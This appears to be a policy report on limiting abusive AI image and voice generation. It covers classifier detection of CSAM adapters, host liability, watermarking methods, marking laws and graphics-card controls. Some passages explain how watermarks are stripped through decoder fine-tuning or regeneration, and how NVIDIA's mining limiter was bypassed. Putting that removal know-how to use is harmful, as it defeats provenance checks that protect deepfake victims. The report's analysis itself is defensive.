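1. The site loads the adapter into its base model and feeds in random noise, with no prompt.
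2. The model runs through 30 denoising steps. At each step the software records activations, the numbers that pass between the model's inner layers.
3. The software averages these numbers over the steps and repeats the process with fresh noise:

 signature = sum of the recorded activations ÷ (number of noise samples × number of steps)

4. A simple classifier compares the signature with those of known adapters and labels it ordinary, adult sexual or CSAM.

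The software never converts the result into a viewable picture. The method works because an adapter changes how the model processes even random noise, and adapters trained on similar material tend to cause similar changes.

Comparing the adapters' weights directly would be simpler, but a classifier could then learn to recognise large files instead of sexual content, because sexual adapters on Civitai had a median rank of 64, against 32 for ordinary ones. The researchers tested this by rescaling the weights without changing what the adapters do. The chance that a weight-based classifier scored a random sexual adapter higher than a random ordinary one fell from 92% to 83%, while for Gaussian probing it rose from 92% to 94%.

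For the main test, authorised organisations gave the researchers access to adapters specialised for CSAM: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for Stable Diffusion XL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. The researchers compared these with about 1,000 ordinary and adult sexual adapters from Civitai. Gaussian probing caught all 126 CSAM adapters. It also wrongly flagged under 1% of the ordinary ones for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.21% for FLUX.

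The WebWire press release *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes this as "100 percent accuracy". That figure covers only the CSAM adapters and leaves out false alarms, which matter a great deal on a large site. Suppose a site holds 100 adapters specialised for CSAM and 99,900 ordinary ones.

| Base model | False alarms | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
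|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 or XL, at a 1% error rate | 999 | 100 | 9% |
| FLUX.1-dev, at a 4.21% error rate | 4,206 | 100 | 2% |

With FLUX, a moderator would review about 43 flagged adapters to find one real case. At ten minutes each, checking every flagged adapter would take one person about 18 working weeks. The classifier also labelled 2% to 4% of adult sexual adapters as CSAM. Some of those labels may be correct, since the researchers couldn't rule out that the adapters' makers had used abuse images.

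These numbers rule out deleting adapters or reporting their makers to the police based on the classifier alone. They are manageable if the site holds back a flagged adapter while a person examines its description, sample pictures and uploader. The site could also flag only the highest scores, at the risk of missing some CSAM adapters. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. The researchers used 512 noise samples for each Stable Diffusion adapter, which is roughly the work of making 512 pictures. At one second per sample, 100 cards would take about six days to check 100,000 adapters.

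The perfect detection rate is uncertain because the samples are small. A classifier that misses about 15% of such adapters could plausibly still catch 18 out of 18, and one that misses about 4% could plausibly catch 74 out of 74. The CSAM adapters may also have differed from the Civitai ones in who made them or with what software, and the classifier could have picked up on that. Controlled tests with adult content suggest that probing mostly responds to the content, though for Stable Diffusion XL it also responded to quirks of particular datasets. The researchers do not claim near-perfect detection in real use.

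Gaussian probing looks only for adapters trained directly on abuse images. It can miss a harmless-looking adapter of a child that a user later combines with a sexual one, and it has not been shown to work on complete base models or video generators. It also can't detect missing consent. An adapter trained on an actress's publicity photographs may contain nothing sexual, and one trained on a willing adult model may be lawful. For adapters depicting real adults, a site still needs either a flat ban like Civitai's or evidence of permission.

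In the UK, the numbers a model produces after 30 denoising steps might themselves count as an indecent image, because someone could convert them into a picture. A British site would be wise to become an authorised tester before running a program that produces them.

### Who is responsible for an uploaded model

The law can leave a host immune from liability, make it remove harmful models when somebody complains, or require it to look for them. The United States leans towards the first approach, the EU towards the second and the UK towards the third, but all three wrote their rules mainly for posts and pictures.

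In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. An adapter uploaded by a user fits that description well, so a host can generally ignore a victim's complaint without becoming liable for the file. Section 230 doesn't cover federal crimes, so if a court found that an abuse image could be recovered from an adapter, a site that knowingly distributed the adapter could face prosecution.

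Section 230 is a weaker defence for apps, because it doesn't protect material that the site helped to create. A victim could argue that Hugging Face helped make a fake nude image when its own servers ran the model. The company could answer that one user wrote the app, another typed the request, and it only supplied the servers. The same dispute would probably arise if Minnesota applied its law on nudification sites to Hugging Face, since Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws.

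A class action against Stability AI may clarify how far responsibility extends along the supply chain. According to the law firm Lieff Cabraser, the suit is on behalf of people whose childhood photographs were turned into sexual images with apps built on the company's models. Stability AI made those models itself, so a win for the plaintiffs would not remove a host's immunity, but it would encourage lawyers to test that immunity.

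Congress could also require removal after a complaint. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline applies to intimate images. That would include such images when they appear as samples on an adapter's page, but not the adapter itself. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced a bill that would require platforms to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Unless such a law also covers models, a site could delete the images and keep distributing the adapter used to make them.

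The EU's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal content until the host knows about it, after which the host must act quickly. Illegal content includes information that breaks the law through a related activity, so the term can cover model weights. But a complaint gives the host knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A host can easily do this for an app that undresses a test photograph. For an adapter that generates images of a named adult, it is unclear whether the EU's nudification ban applies, so a host could reasonably say that the complaint didn't establish anything illegal.

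Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, relays the argument that the EU's ban won't address the real problem because undressing tools don't have to be apps. The argument is persuasive for tools that people download, but the ones AI Forensics monitored are apps. Anyone who publishes such an app commercially could count as its provider under the ban, and Hugging Face could lose its protection as a host if it ignored a clear complaint.

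The Digital Services Act also forbids authorities from imposing a general duty to monitor what users upload. A host can still screen voluntarily without losing its protection from liability. Data-protection law may require more. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a classified-advertising site had to check adverts for sensitive personal data before publishing them, and could not use its protection as a host to avoid that duty. A woman could argue that the same duty applies to a site hosting an adapter that generates sexual images of her, although a file of weights is much harder to check than an advert.

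Britain's Online Safety Act comes closest to a duty to screen. It covers "data of any description" that users share, which is broad enough to include model weights. Sites must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering the most serious kinds, and remove illegal content once they know of it. An adapter made for generating CSAM can qualify as illegal content because of the UK's new law on tools for making such material, but an adapter made to depict an adult is harder to classify.

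The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Hugging Face's revenue was running at about $100 million a year in June 2026, according to Transformer, so its maximum fine would be £18 million. Requiring a company of that size to match known files and test image apps would be proportionate. Requiring a volunteer-run archive to probe every adapter would be harder to justify.

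Civitai responded to the Act by blocking visitors from the UK in July 2025, saying that compliance was beyond a team of its size. The block reduces British users' access to the site, but it does not protect British people whose likenesses are used by someone in another country. A law that set out a short list of affordable checks might keep more small sites within the regulator's reach.

### Pressure through payments

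Payment companies got Civitai to act within weeks, without having to prove that any model was illegal. After the ban, many Civitai users moved their models to a similar site, Tensor.Art, 404 Media (2025) reports. By July 2025, payment processors had pressured Tensor.Art into restricting pornographic and celebrity models too, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

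Pressure from payment companies works best when a site depends on card payments from the people who use the objectionable models. Hugging Face has other sources of income, and an archive that charges nothing has no card processor to lose. Payment companies also act mainly in their own commercial interests. On both Civitai and Tensor.Art, they pushed out lawful sexual content along with models of real people, and an artist who loses a lawful model this way has no court or regulator to appeal to. Their intervention was useful when no law addressed the problem, but it is a poor permanent substitute for a rule that distinguishes abuse from pornography.

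### Whether surviving copies defeat removal

The copies on Hugging Face are good evidence that some users will preserve what another site removes. Kamachee and colleagues call the claim that this makes removal useless the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, and they answer it with evidence from online piracy. One study they cite found that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though the pirated copies still existed. Another found that people shifted to legal sources when search engines ranked piracy sites lower.

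The comparison supports only a modest claim, because legal sales are an indirect measure of piracy. If people bought 100 films and pirated 100, an 11% to 14% rise in sales would replace at most 11 to 14 of the pirated copies, so most of the piracy could continue. Film fans also had a legal way to get the same film. Someone who can't find an adapter for making images of a classmate may give up, which is a better result than a sale, or may use a nudification website instead, in which case removing the adapter hasn't helped the victim.

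Civitai's ban offers more direct but incomplete evidence. The 5,000 copies found on Hugging Face were about a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted, and they were harder to find than the originals. If users saved the most popular models first, that tenth could account for a much larger share of use. Nobody has measured how many people stopped making intimate images after the ban.

An archive also becomes less useful over time, because its adapters fit the base models of 2025 and depict people who already had an adapter by then. Anyone who wants to depict a newly famous singer, or to use an incompatible newer model, needs someone to make another adapter and somewhere to share it. A ban on new uploads can therefore grow more effective, even if every old file survives. But such bans are becoming less important as reference photographs replace adapters.

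The piracy evidence applies best to people who will make only a little effort, and users who combine base models and adapters at home have already made more effort than that. Kamachee and colleagues note that many of those who make fake intimate images are under 18. A teenager with a phone is more likely to use a free app in a browser, and Hugging Face can filter or shut down such an app on its own servers, even if copies of the model exist elsewhere.

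## Watermarks and labels when the user controls the software

When a picture made on a home computer reaches a content platform, a newsroom or the police, somebody there may need to know whether a model made it and, if so, which one. A developer can provide three kinds of evidence. Signed metadata is a statement of origin stored in the picture's file. An added watermark is a hidden signal that a separate program adds to the finished picture. A built-in watermark comes from the model's weights, so the model produces the signal and the picture together.

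### Signed metadata and added watermarks

The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google. The software that makes a picture writes a record of what it did, adds a hash of the picture and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone who receives the file can check the signature against a certificate that identifies the signer, then recalculate the hash, which will no longer match if even one pixel has changed.

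A signed record of a picture's origin is hard to forge without the key, but it is easily lost. Screenshots don't include it, and many websites delete metadata when people upload pictures. A missing record therefore doesn't prove anything about where a picture came from, though a valid one is good evidence.

A watermark added after an image is generated is in the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot. Companies that run models on their own servers generally prefer this kind because it works with any model and customers can't reach the program that adds it. People who run a model at home choose the program themselves. Stable Diffusion came with this kind of watermark, but *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that it depended on a single line of code, which users could delete. Signed metadata is just as optional, because the weights work the same whether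 or not the software writes it.

### A watermark trained into the decoder

Fernandez and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tried to remove that choice by putting the watermark into the decoder, the part of a model such as Stable Diffusion that expands the compressed picture to full size at the end. Their method, Stable Signature, has two stages.

1. The developer trains two networks together. One hides a 48-bit message in a picture, and the other, the extractor, tries to read it after software has cropped, compressed or otherwise altered the picture. The developer then discards the network that hides messages and keeps the extractor.
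2. The developer chooses one fixed message and fine-tunes the decoder until the extractor can read that message in whatever the decoder draws. Training minimises:

 loss = error in the extracted message + λ × visible difference from the original decoder's picture

A larger λ keeps the picture closer to the original but makes the message harder to read after editing. The second stage needs fewer than 500 pictures and takes about a minute on one graphics card, so computing time is no reason for a developer to skip it. The decoder learns to hide the signal in textured areas, where people don't notice it, and not in plain backgrounds, so pictures with large plain areas are harder to mark.

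Someone who downloads the model and runs it in ComfyUI with the supplied decoder gets watermarked pictures automatically, with no separate watermarking step to switch off.

### The detection test

To check a picture, the developer runs the extractor and counts how many of the 48 bits match the chosen message. In an unmarked picture each bit should match about half the time, like a coin toss, so the average is 24 matches. The chance of 41 or more is the number of ways to get at least 41 matches, divided by the number of possible messages:

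87,825,941 ÷ 2⁴⁸ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷

That is about three in 10 million. The threshold can be stricter or looser:

| Matches required, out of 48 | False alarms per billion unmarked pictures |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1,653 |
| 41 | 312 |
| 44 | 0.8 |

A content platform that receives a billion pictures a day could have people review 312 false alarms. By contrast, Fernandez and colleagues calculate that the best detector they knew of for unmarked AI pictures would wrongly flag 10 million pictures a day and miss half of the generated ones. The formula assumes that the extracted bits behave like coin tosses, but the bits from an ordinary extractor are biased and tend to agree with one another, so the researchers had to correct for this before relying on the formula.

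The same test can identify individual users if each has a copy with a different message. With 1,000 copies there are 1,000 chances of a false match, so the threshold has to rise to 44 to keep the overall risk below one in a million. The researchers estimated that, with 100,000 users, the test identifies the right one for 98% of unedited pictures but only 40% after a combination of edits.

Open-weight developers can't easily use watermarks to trace outputs to individual users. Everybody normally downloads the same file, so the watermark's message identifies the model, not the person. A hosting site could give each account a decoder that embeds a different message, but it would then need a register of everyone who downloaded the model, including people with no bad intentions. The register would also identify the wrong person whenever someone used a copy passed on by the original downloader.

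The developer also has to decide who gets the extractor. If it is public, any newsroom can check a picture, but people can also use it to remove marks or add them to genuine photographs. Fernandez and colleagues recommend keeping it private. Police would then depend on the developer's help, which may be slow if the developer is abroad.

### A watermark in the starting noise

Tree-Ring, which Yuxin Wen and colleagues introduced in 2023, marks the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, instead of changing the weights or the finished picture. The program converts the noise into a map of frequencies, writes a fixed pattern into a set of rings around the map's centre, and converts the map back into noise. The model then removes noise as usual.

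To check a picture, the developer runs the model backwards to estimate the starting noise and measures:

distance = average difference between the recovered rings and the fixed pattern

If the distance is much smaller than it is for unmarked pictures, that is evidence of the watermark. Rings look the same when rotated, which helps the mark survive when someone rotates the picture. But checking for the mark requires running a diffusion model backwards, which takes many steps. At one second per picture, checking a billion pictures a day would occupy about 11,600 graphics cards.

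A watermark placed in the starting noise is as optional for a home user as signed metadata, because the user's own program generates the noise and the model works with any noise. *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a picture started from ordinary noise has no mark. The method suits a company that generates pictures on its own servers.

### A watermark for cloned voices

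AudioSeal, which Robin San Roman and colleagues at Meta released in 2024, adds a faint sound to finished speech as a watermark. The developer trains the network that generates the watermark alongside a detector. During training, software edits the recordings and removes the watermark from random stretches. The detector learns to score every sample of a recording, 16,000 per second, so it can find one cloned sentence inside a genuine interview.

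AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message that identifies which model made a recording. The detector uses its scores to determine whether the recording has a mark, because the message is too short to be a good test by itself. An unmarked recording would match all 16 bits by chance once in 65,536 tries.

Because AudioSeal runs after the voice model, a fraudster at home can leave it out. Its developers later tried a built-in version for models that generate music. They watermarked all the training recordings, so the model learned to produce watermarked sound. They could detect more than 75% of the output even after the model was fine-tuned, with one false alarm per 1,000 unmarked recordings. That false-alarm rate is about 3,000 times that of the 48-bit picture test, and at that rate a phone company would wrongly flag about 1,000 of every million genuine calls. An ordinary phone line also discards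 the higher frequencies and compresses the rest, which could weaken the watermark further.

### Compression, editing and regeneration

JPEG compression saves space mainly by discarding the finest detail in a picture. *AngelFingerprint* (2026), a watermark for photo-editing models, therefore hides its signal in medium-fine detail, which compression at medium or high quality tends to keep.

The newest full set of results comes from Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*. They built a 64-bit watermark called DistSeal into either the decoder or the main network that removes noise. The table gives the average share of bits the extractor read correctly. The last column is calculated for a test with at most one false alarm in a million.

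| Watermark | Unedited | Compressed | Several edits combined | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature, whole picture | 99% | 88% | 92% | 85% |
| Stable Signature, only one region redrawn | 89% | Not listed | 78% | 85% |
| DistSeal in the main network | 99.5% | 98.9% | 83.4% | 80% |
| DistSeal in the decoder | 99.99% | 99.7% | 91.3% | 80% |

The two teams edited their pictures differently, so DistSeal's higher number doesn't mean it is the better watermark. The gap between each number and the last column is more informative. An average of 83.4% passes only narrowly, so many individual pictures must fail.

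The second row matters most for nudification. When inpainting keeps the original pixels outside the replaced region, only that region contains the watermark. In tests by Fernandez and colleagues, it covered 27% of the picture on average. The average result barely passed the detection threshold before further editing, and ordinary cropping or brightening brought it below. A watermark that works well on fully generated landscapes may therefore do poorly on a photograph in which somebody has replaced only the clothes.

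Tests by outsiders have also been less favourable. In *SleeperMark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) detected Stable Signature in 99.8% of unedited pictures, but in only 63% after compression and 29% after resizing. Fernandez and colleagues had reported 91% of bits correct after resizing, which would usually be enough to detect the watermark. The two tests used different models and settings, so a developer needs results for its own model and for the changes that content platforms make to pictures.

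Regeneration, in which another network compresses and redraws the picture, is a harder test. Fernandez and colleagues found that most such networks removed the watermark only when the typical pixel error exceeded about 5% of the brightness range, but in the worst case an error under 4% was enough. At *Erasing the Invisible*, a watermark-removal competition held with the NeurIPS conference in 2024, the winning team removed about 95% of the watermarks with little visible damage. Watermarks built into the model are no safer from these attacks than those added afterward, because the attacker only has to change the picture.

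### Fine-tuning the model

According to Mai and colleagues, research on whether fine-tuning removes watermarks is mixed. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in where the watermark sits, whether the user is trying to remove it, and whether it appears in every picture.

Fernandez and colleagues tried to remove the Stable Signature watermark by fine-tuning the decoder, but the pictures deteriorated before the watermark disappeared. Hu and colleagues used a different kind of fine-tuning on a watermarked version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. More than 94% of its pictures then escaped detection, and they looked almost the same as before. The sample was only 100 pictures, but the result is convincing because the detector was lenient, allowing about one false alarm in 10,000, and a stricter one would have missed even more.

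Removing the watermark took about 14 minutes on one professional graphics card. It took six days without access to the encoder, which compresses pictures. Photo-editing software needs the encoder to read the user's photograph, so its developer can't withhold it. In any case, only one person has to do the work and can then share the unmarked decoder.

Ordinary adapters give a different result because they usually change the main network and leave the decoder alone. Rebuffi and colleagues conclude that a watermark in the decoder is unaffected by changes to the main network but vulnerable if someone replaces the decoder. A watermark in the main network survives changes to the decoder, but LoRA training can erase it. *GaussMarker* (2025) reports that an earlier method, AquaLoRA, moved the watermark into the main network to resist users who can open the model's files.

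Wang and colleagues tested how well AquaLoRA's watermark and their own, SleeperMark, survive normal customisation. The table shows how often they detected each watermark, with at most one false alarm in a million. DreamBooth changes every weight in the main network.

| Fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | AquaLoRA | SleeperMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| Small adapter, 20 steps | 81.8% | 99.9% |
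| Small adapter, 200 steps | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Small adapter, 2,000 steps | 0% | 99.2% |
| DreamBooth, 200 steps | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| DreamBooth, 1,000 steps | 0.3% | 93.4% |

The people who fine-tuned these models weren't trying to remove the watermarks. *Cert-LAS* (2026) calls such ordinary fine-tuning an "unintentional attack" and tests it separately from deliberate removal. *RoMa* (Xie, Min and colleagues, 2025) also describes existing model watermarks as vulnerable to fine-tuning. A hobbyist who trains an adapter on a favourite cartoon could therefore erase AquaLoRA's watermark without knowing it was there.

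Wang and colleagues designed SleeperMark to help a company prove that someone has copied its model, not to label pictures. The watermark appears only when the prompt includes a secret phrase. Because the model learns to connect the watermark with that phrase alone, later training on dogs or cartoons barely affects the watermark.

SleeperMark, which makes a model watermark its images when the prompt contains a particular phrase, could help regulators investigate nudification sites. A regulator who knows the phrase could enter it on a site that accepts text prompts and look for the watermark in the result, which would identify the model the site uses. The operator could prevent this by rewriting prompts or by offering only buttons. SleeperMark would not help a platform that finds an intimate picture and doesn't know how it was made.

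Among these methods, a watermark in the decoder is the better choice for labelling pictures from home computers, because it survives most adapters. A determined user can still get around it, or switch to an older model without one. As with concept removal, nearly all the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion rather than large video models.

### Marking duties in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a form that machines can read and detect. The marking must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Cooley, a law firm. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the same date. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to €15 million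 or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover Article 50, so a company that publishes a complete image program has to mark the program's output. A company that publishes only weights can argue that Article 50 doesn't apply to it, because a model isn't a system. The Act's recitals weaken that argument a little, because they say that developers can build marking into a model to help the companies that use it.

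Under the first draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking, from December 2025, companies would combine signed metadata with a hidden watermark, and developers of open-weight models would put a mark in the weights before release. Even as a draft, it shows that regulators considered built-in watermarks achievable. If regulators treat them as the state of the art, a developer that ships only a removable watermarking program will find it harder to claim that nothing better was feasible.

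Article 50 also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial, but it exempts personal, non-professional use. Someone who makes a fake at home for private reasons therefore has no duty under the Act to label it.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, took effect on 2 August 2026 after another law, AB 853, postponed it. It covers companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users or visitors. They must put a hidden disclosure of the company's name, the system and the time of creation into images, video and audio. They must also offer the public a free tool for detecting the disclosure.

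The threshold works badly for open weights because nobody can count the people who run a downloaded model at home. Under the Act, a company that licenses its generator must also require licensees to keep the disclosure working, and must withdraw the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. This gives a developer some power over businesses that have a contract with it, but not over home users.

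AB 853 adds a duty that addresses open weights more directly. From 1 January 2027, a site that offers generators for download may not knowingly provide one that lacks the required disclosures. Read literally, this could make Hugging Face remove Stable Diffusion 1.5 and thousands of other models that predate built-in watermarks. Because the ban covers only knowing violations, the site has a defence until someone tells it about a particular model. A court would also have to decide whether a model meets the requirement if its disclosure depends on a program that users can remove. The rule may not cover adapters, because they can't generate anything on their own.

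From January 2027, the same law requires large content platforms to check for standard provenance records and show users what they find, and it bars them from knowingly deleting those records. This fixes one of the main weaknesses of signed metadata, but only for pictures that had it to begin with.

China's labelling rules have applied since September 2025. Services must put a visible or audible label on much of their AI content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Content platforms must check the metadata and warn viewers about material that is, or appears to be, AI-generated. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove a label or supply tools to do so.

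| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that publishes weights | Covered if it supplies a complete system; disputed for weights alone | Covered above a million monthly users, whom it can't count | Probably not covered unless it also runs a service |
| Site that distributes weights | No marking duty as a host | May not knowingly offer unmarked generators from January 2027 | No clear duty for weights |
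| Person generating at home | None for personal use | No marking duty | Must declare AI content when posting it |

China's approach puts most of the responsibility on services and platforms. Alibaba has to label videos that customers make on its Chinese service, but someone who downloads its Wan model can make the same video with no label. California's rule for hosting sites comes closest to requiring built-in watermarks, but it could push small projects off American sites because volunteers may not know how to add a watermark. A standard decoder watermark that anyone could apply in a minute would make the rule much easier to defend.

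### Usefulness by type of harm

Labels help most when the harm depends on people believing that a fake is real. If a platform detects a watermark in a fake video of a politician, it can warn viewers before they share it. But people may come to trust images and videos that carry no warning, which would help anyone who uses a model that doesn't add watermarks. Platforms can reduce this risk by telling users that a missing label doesn't prove something is real.

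A parent who hears a cloned voice of their daughter crying on the phone sees no label and has no detector. A watermark is more useful after the call, if the fraudster used a company's voice service and the company can match a recording of the call to an account.

A sexual fake harms the person in it even when everybody knows it is fake. A watermark may help a woman persuade her employer or school that a picture isn't genuine, but it doesn't undo the humiliation or stop people from sharing the picture. A law that accepted labelling as a sufficient safeguard against fake intimate imagery would therefore leave much of the harm unaddressed.

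Police can use a watermark to link pictures from different places to one model. Mai and colleagues add that developers can use watermarks to monitor the abusive material people share, though not what they make and keep. But every copy of an open-weight model normally leaves the same mark, so a watermark alone can't show whether a suspect made a picture or downloaded it.

Child-protection investigators have to be especially careful with watermarks, because a watermark shows only that a picture passed through a particular decoder. An offender can produce a watermarked picture by altering a photograph of a real child with a model that adds watermarks. If investigators take the watermark as a sign that no real child is involved and give priority to other cases, they may leave that child in danger.

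## Controls built into graphics cards, phones and other devices

A control built into a graphics card or phone could act while a person is making or opening a picture, whereas watermark checks begin only after somebody shares the picture or the police seize it. The control could work without help from the model's developer or a hosting site. It could slow a particular kind of calculation, refuse to run unapproved models, or check pictures for forbidden content.

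### What a graphics card can observe

A graphics card receives blocks of numbers and short programs for processing them. When it runs an image generator, nearly all the work is multiplying matrices. The driver, the manufacturer's software that passes work from the computer to the card, could record the sizes of those matrices, their order and the time each step takes. Each model has its own arrangement of layers, so this record might be enough to recognise a well-known model such as FLUX.1.

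Monitoring a graphics card's operations would reveal almost nothing about the picture being generated. At the same image size and number of steps, a diffusion model performs the same operations on different numbers whether it is generating a bowl of fruit or a nude. Detecting matrix multiplication wouldn't identify a generator either, since games use it to sharpen their graphics, photo editors to remove grain and video-call programs to blur the background.

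A graphics card handles a recognisable picture when it sends one to the screen. But a check at that point would have to examine everything the screen shows, including films, medical scans and family photographs, and it would miss pictures the user saved without opening.

### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The best-known attempt to slow one kind of calculation on graphics cards targeted cryptocurrency mining. In early 2021 gamers struggled to find graphics cards because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid coins to whoever ran a certain calculation fastest and most often. NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the RTX 3060, on sale from 25 February, would mine Ethereum at about half speed. The driver slowed the card when it detected specific features of the Ethereum calculation. NVIDIA also released a separate line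 of cards for miners, which could not produce graphics.

Halving the mining speed was a sensible way to deter people who mined for money. Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day. At the list price of $329, the card would pay for itself in about 66 days at full speed and twice that at half speed.

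To stop owners from installing altered software, the card checked for NVIDIA's digital signature on the driver and on the BIOS, the built-in software that starts the card. In March NVIDIA itself released a driver for developers that lacked part of the limiter, and cards accepted it because its signature was genuine. NVIDIA withdrew the file, but people already had copies, and as Smith points out, the driver had no expiry date. The damage was limited because the driver worked only on Windows, while large mining businesses preferred Linux, and because some of its other checks for mining still worked.

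AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* notes that the limiter had held for less than a month. NVIDIA then required a newer driver for new RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May. This closed the gap for future buyers but did not affect cards already sold.

Mining software later bypassed the limiter without NVIDIA's help. NVIDIA removed the limiter in October 2022, just under 20 months after introducing it, and didn't mention the change in the driver's release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). One owner's card then mined about twice as fast, a speed it could previously reach only with software that evaded the limit. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reports a smaller gain on a related currency, from 75 million to 103 million calculations a second.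 Ethereum had stopped using mining a month before the removal, so the limiter no longer had much purpose.

A limiter for image generation would be harder to build than one for Ethereum mining, because programmers can rearrange an image generator's arithmetic in many ways and get the same picture. Every Ethereum miner had to run exactly the same calculation, because the network rejected any other result, so NVIDIA had only one calculation to target.

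Slowing the card would also achieve much less against fake nudes than against mining. A miner at half speed loses half the income, but someone making a fake nude on an RTX 5090 would wait eight seconds instead of four. A thousandfold slowdown would make each picture take more than an hour and might put off casual users, but it would make the card useless to every illustrator who generates images lawfully.

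### Running only approved models

A card could instead refuse to run any model that an approving body had not signed. The body would sign a hash of each model that passed its tests, much as C2PA software signs a picture, and the card would check the signature before running the model. Games consoles already check programs this way.

Refusal can happen entirely on the card. Attestation is a related technique that lets a chip prove to somebody elsewhere what software it is running:

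1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and publishes a certificate that lets others check the chip's signatures.
2. When the chip starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of its internal software before running it, and stores the result.
3. The person who wants proof sends a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with the stored hashes, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
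4. The recipient checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.

NVIDIA has offered attestation on its data-centre chips since the H100. A hospital that rents one can confirm that the chip is genuine and in a protected mode before sending patient records to it. The attestation covers the chip's internal software and settings, so to prove which model is running, the operator also needs attestation from the computer's main processor and the software on it.

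Data-centre customers want the proof and operators have a reason to provide it, but nobody outside the home asks for it, and the controls would restrict the card's own owner. NVIDIA's gaming cards check signatures on their own internal software, but they run whatever calculations the owner sends them. A card that allowed only approved models would need to distinguish a model's weights from other data. It would also have to check weights in pieces, because offloading sends a large model to the card one part at a time.

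Maintaining the list of models would be harder than building the check. A list of banned models fails because compressing or slightly altering a file changes its hash. A list of permitted models avoids that problem, but it blocks everything the approving body has not yet examined, including every new adapter. Civitai's users trained 446,000 adapters in 2024. Examining them at ten minutes each would have taken about 40 people a full year, and they would have had no agreed test to apply.

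The scheme could cover only the most capable models and leave hobbyists alone. That might suit someone worried about cyberattacks, but it would exempt most image and voice generators for the same reason that compute thresholds do. Permitting only developers' original releases would block adapters that depict real people, along with adapters for drawing styles. It would still permit the first Stable Diffusion models, unless the approving body rejected them, and any approved photo editor with weak safeguards.

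A narrower use of attestation looks more practical. A developer could encrypt a new model's weights so that they run only alongside its safety filter, in the protected memory of a card that has passed the check. The user could not switch off the filter or train the model further, but prompts and pictures would stay on the user's computer. Film-streaming services protect their highest-quality video on home devices in a similar way. Such a model would not have open weights, so artists would lose their adapters and researchers would lose their access to the weights. Models already in circulation would keep working.

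### How scanners and photo editors recognise banknotes

Checking the content of a picture has a much better precedent. By the 1990s, home scanners and printers could produce passable counterfeit banknotes. In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of wealthy countries, authorised work on a system to prevent this. The Bank for International Settlements (2004) announced the result, the Counterfeit Deterrence System, which several leading hardware and software companies had voluntarily adopted. A photo editor with the system shows an error message instead of opening a scan of a protected note.

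Colour photocopiers use an older method, which detects a pattern of five small circles in a note's design. *Software Detection of Currency* (Murdoch, 2004) reports that covering the circles made no difference in tests of two photo editors, because the editors detected a digital watermark from the American company Digimarc instead. The system still relies on that watermark, and Digimarc's contract with the central banks runs to the end of 2029, according to Currency News.

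Murdoch (2006), in *Software detection of banknote images*, could not get banknote detection software to mistake another picture for money. Adobe had rejected earlier versions because they raised too many false alarms, so the developers had a strong incentive to let doubtful pictures through. As a result, the software misses some altered notes, and Murdoch reports that even minor changes to a picture could prevent detection.

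The system reached a very large number of ordinary devices and blocked ordinary attempts to copy money, and hardly anyone noticed it. Its effect on counterfeiting is less clear. The National Academies' *Is That Real?* (2006) reports that digital copies rose from less than 1% of the fake notes found in the United States in 1995 to 54% in 2005. Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014) reports that inkjet and laser printers accounted for nearly 60% of the $88.7 million in fakes recovered there in fiscal 2013, almost a decade after the central banks' announcement. One woman had made up to $20,000 in fake bills over two years with a Hewlett-Packard printer.

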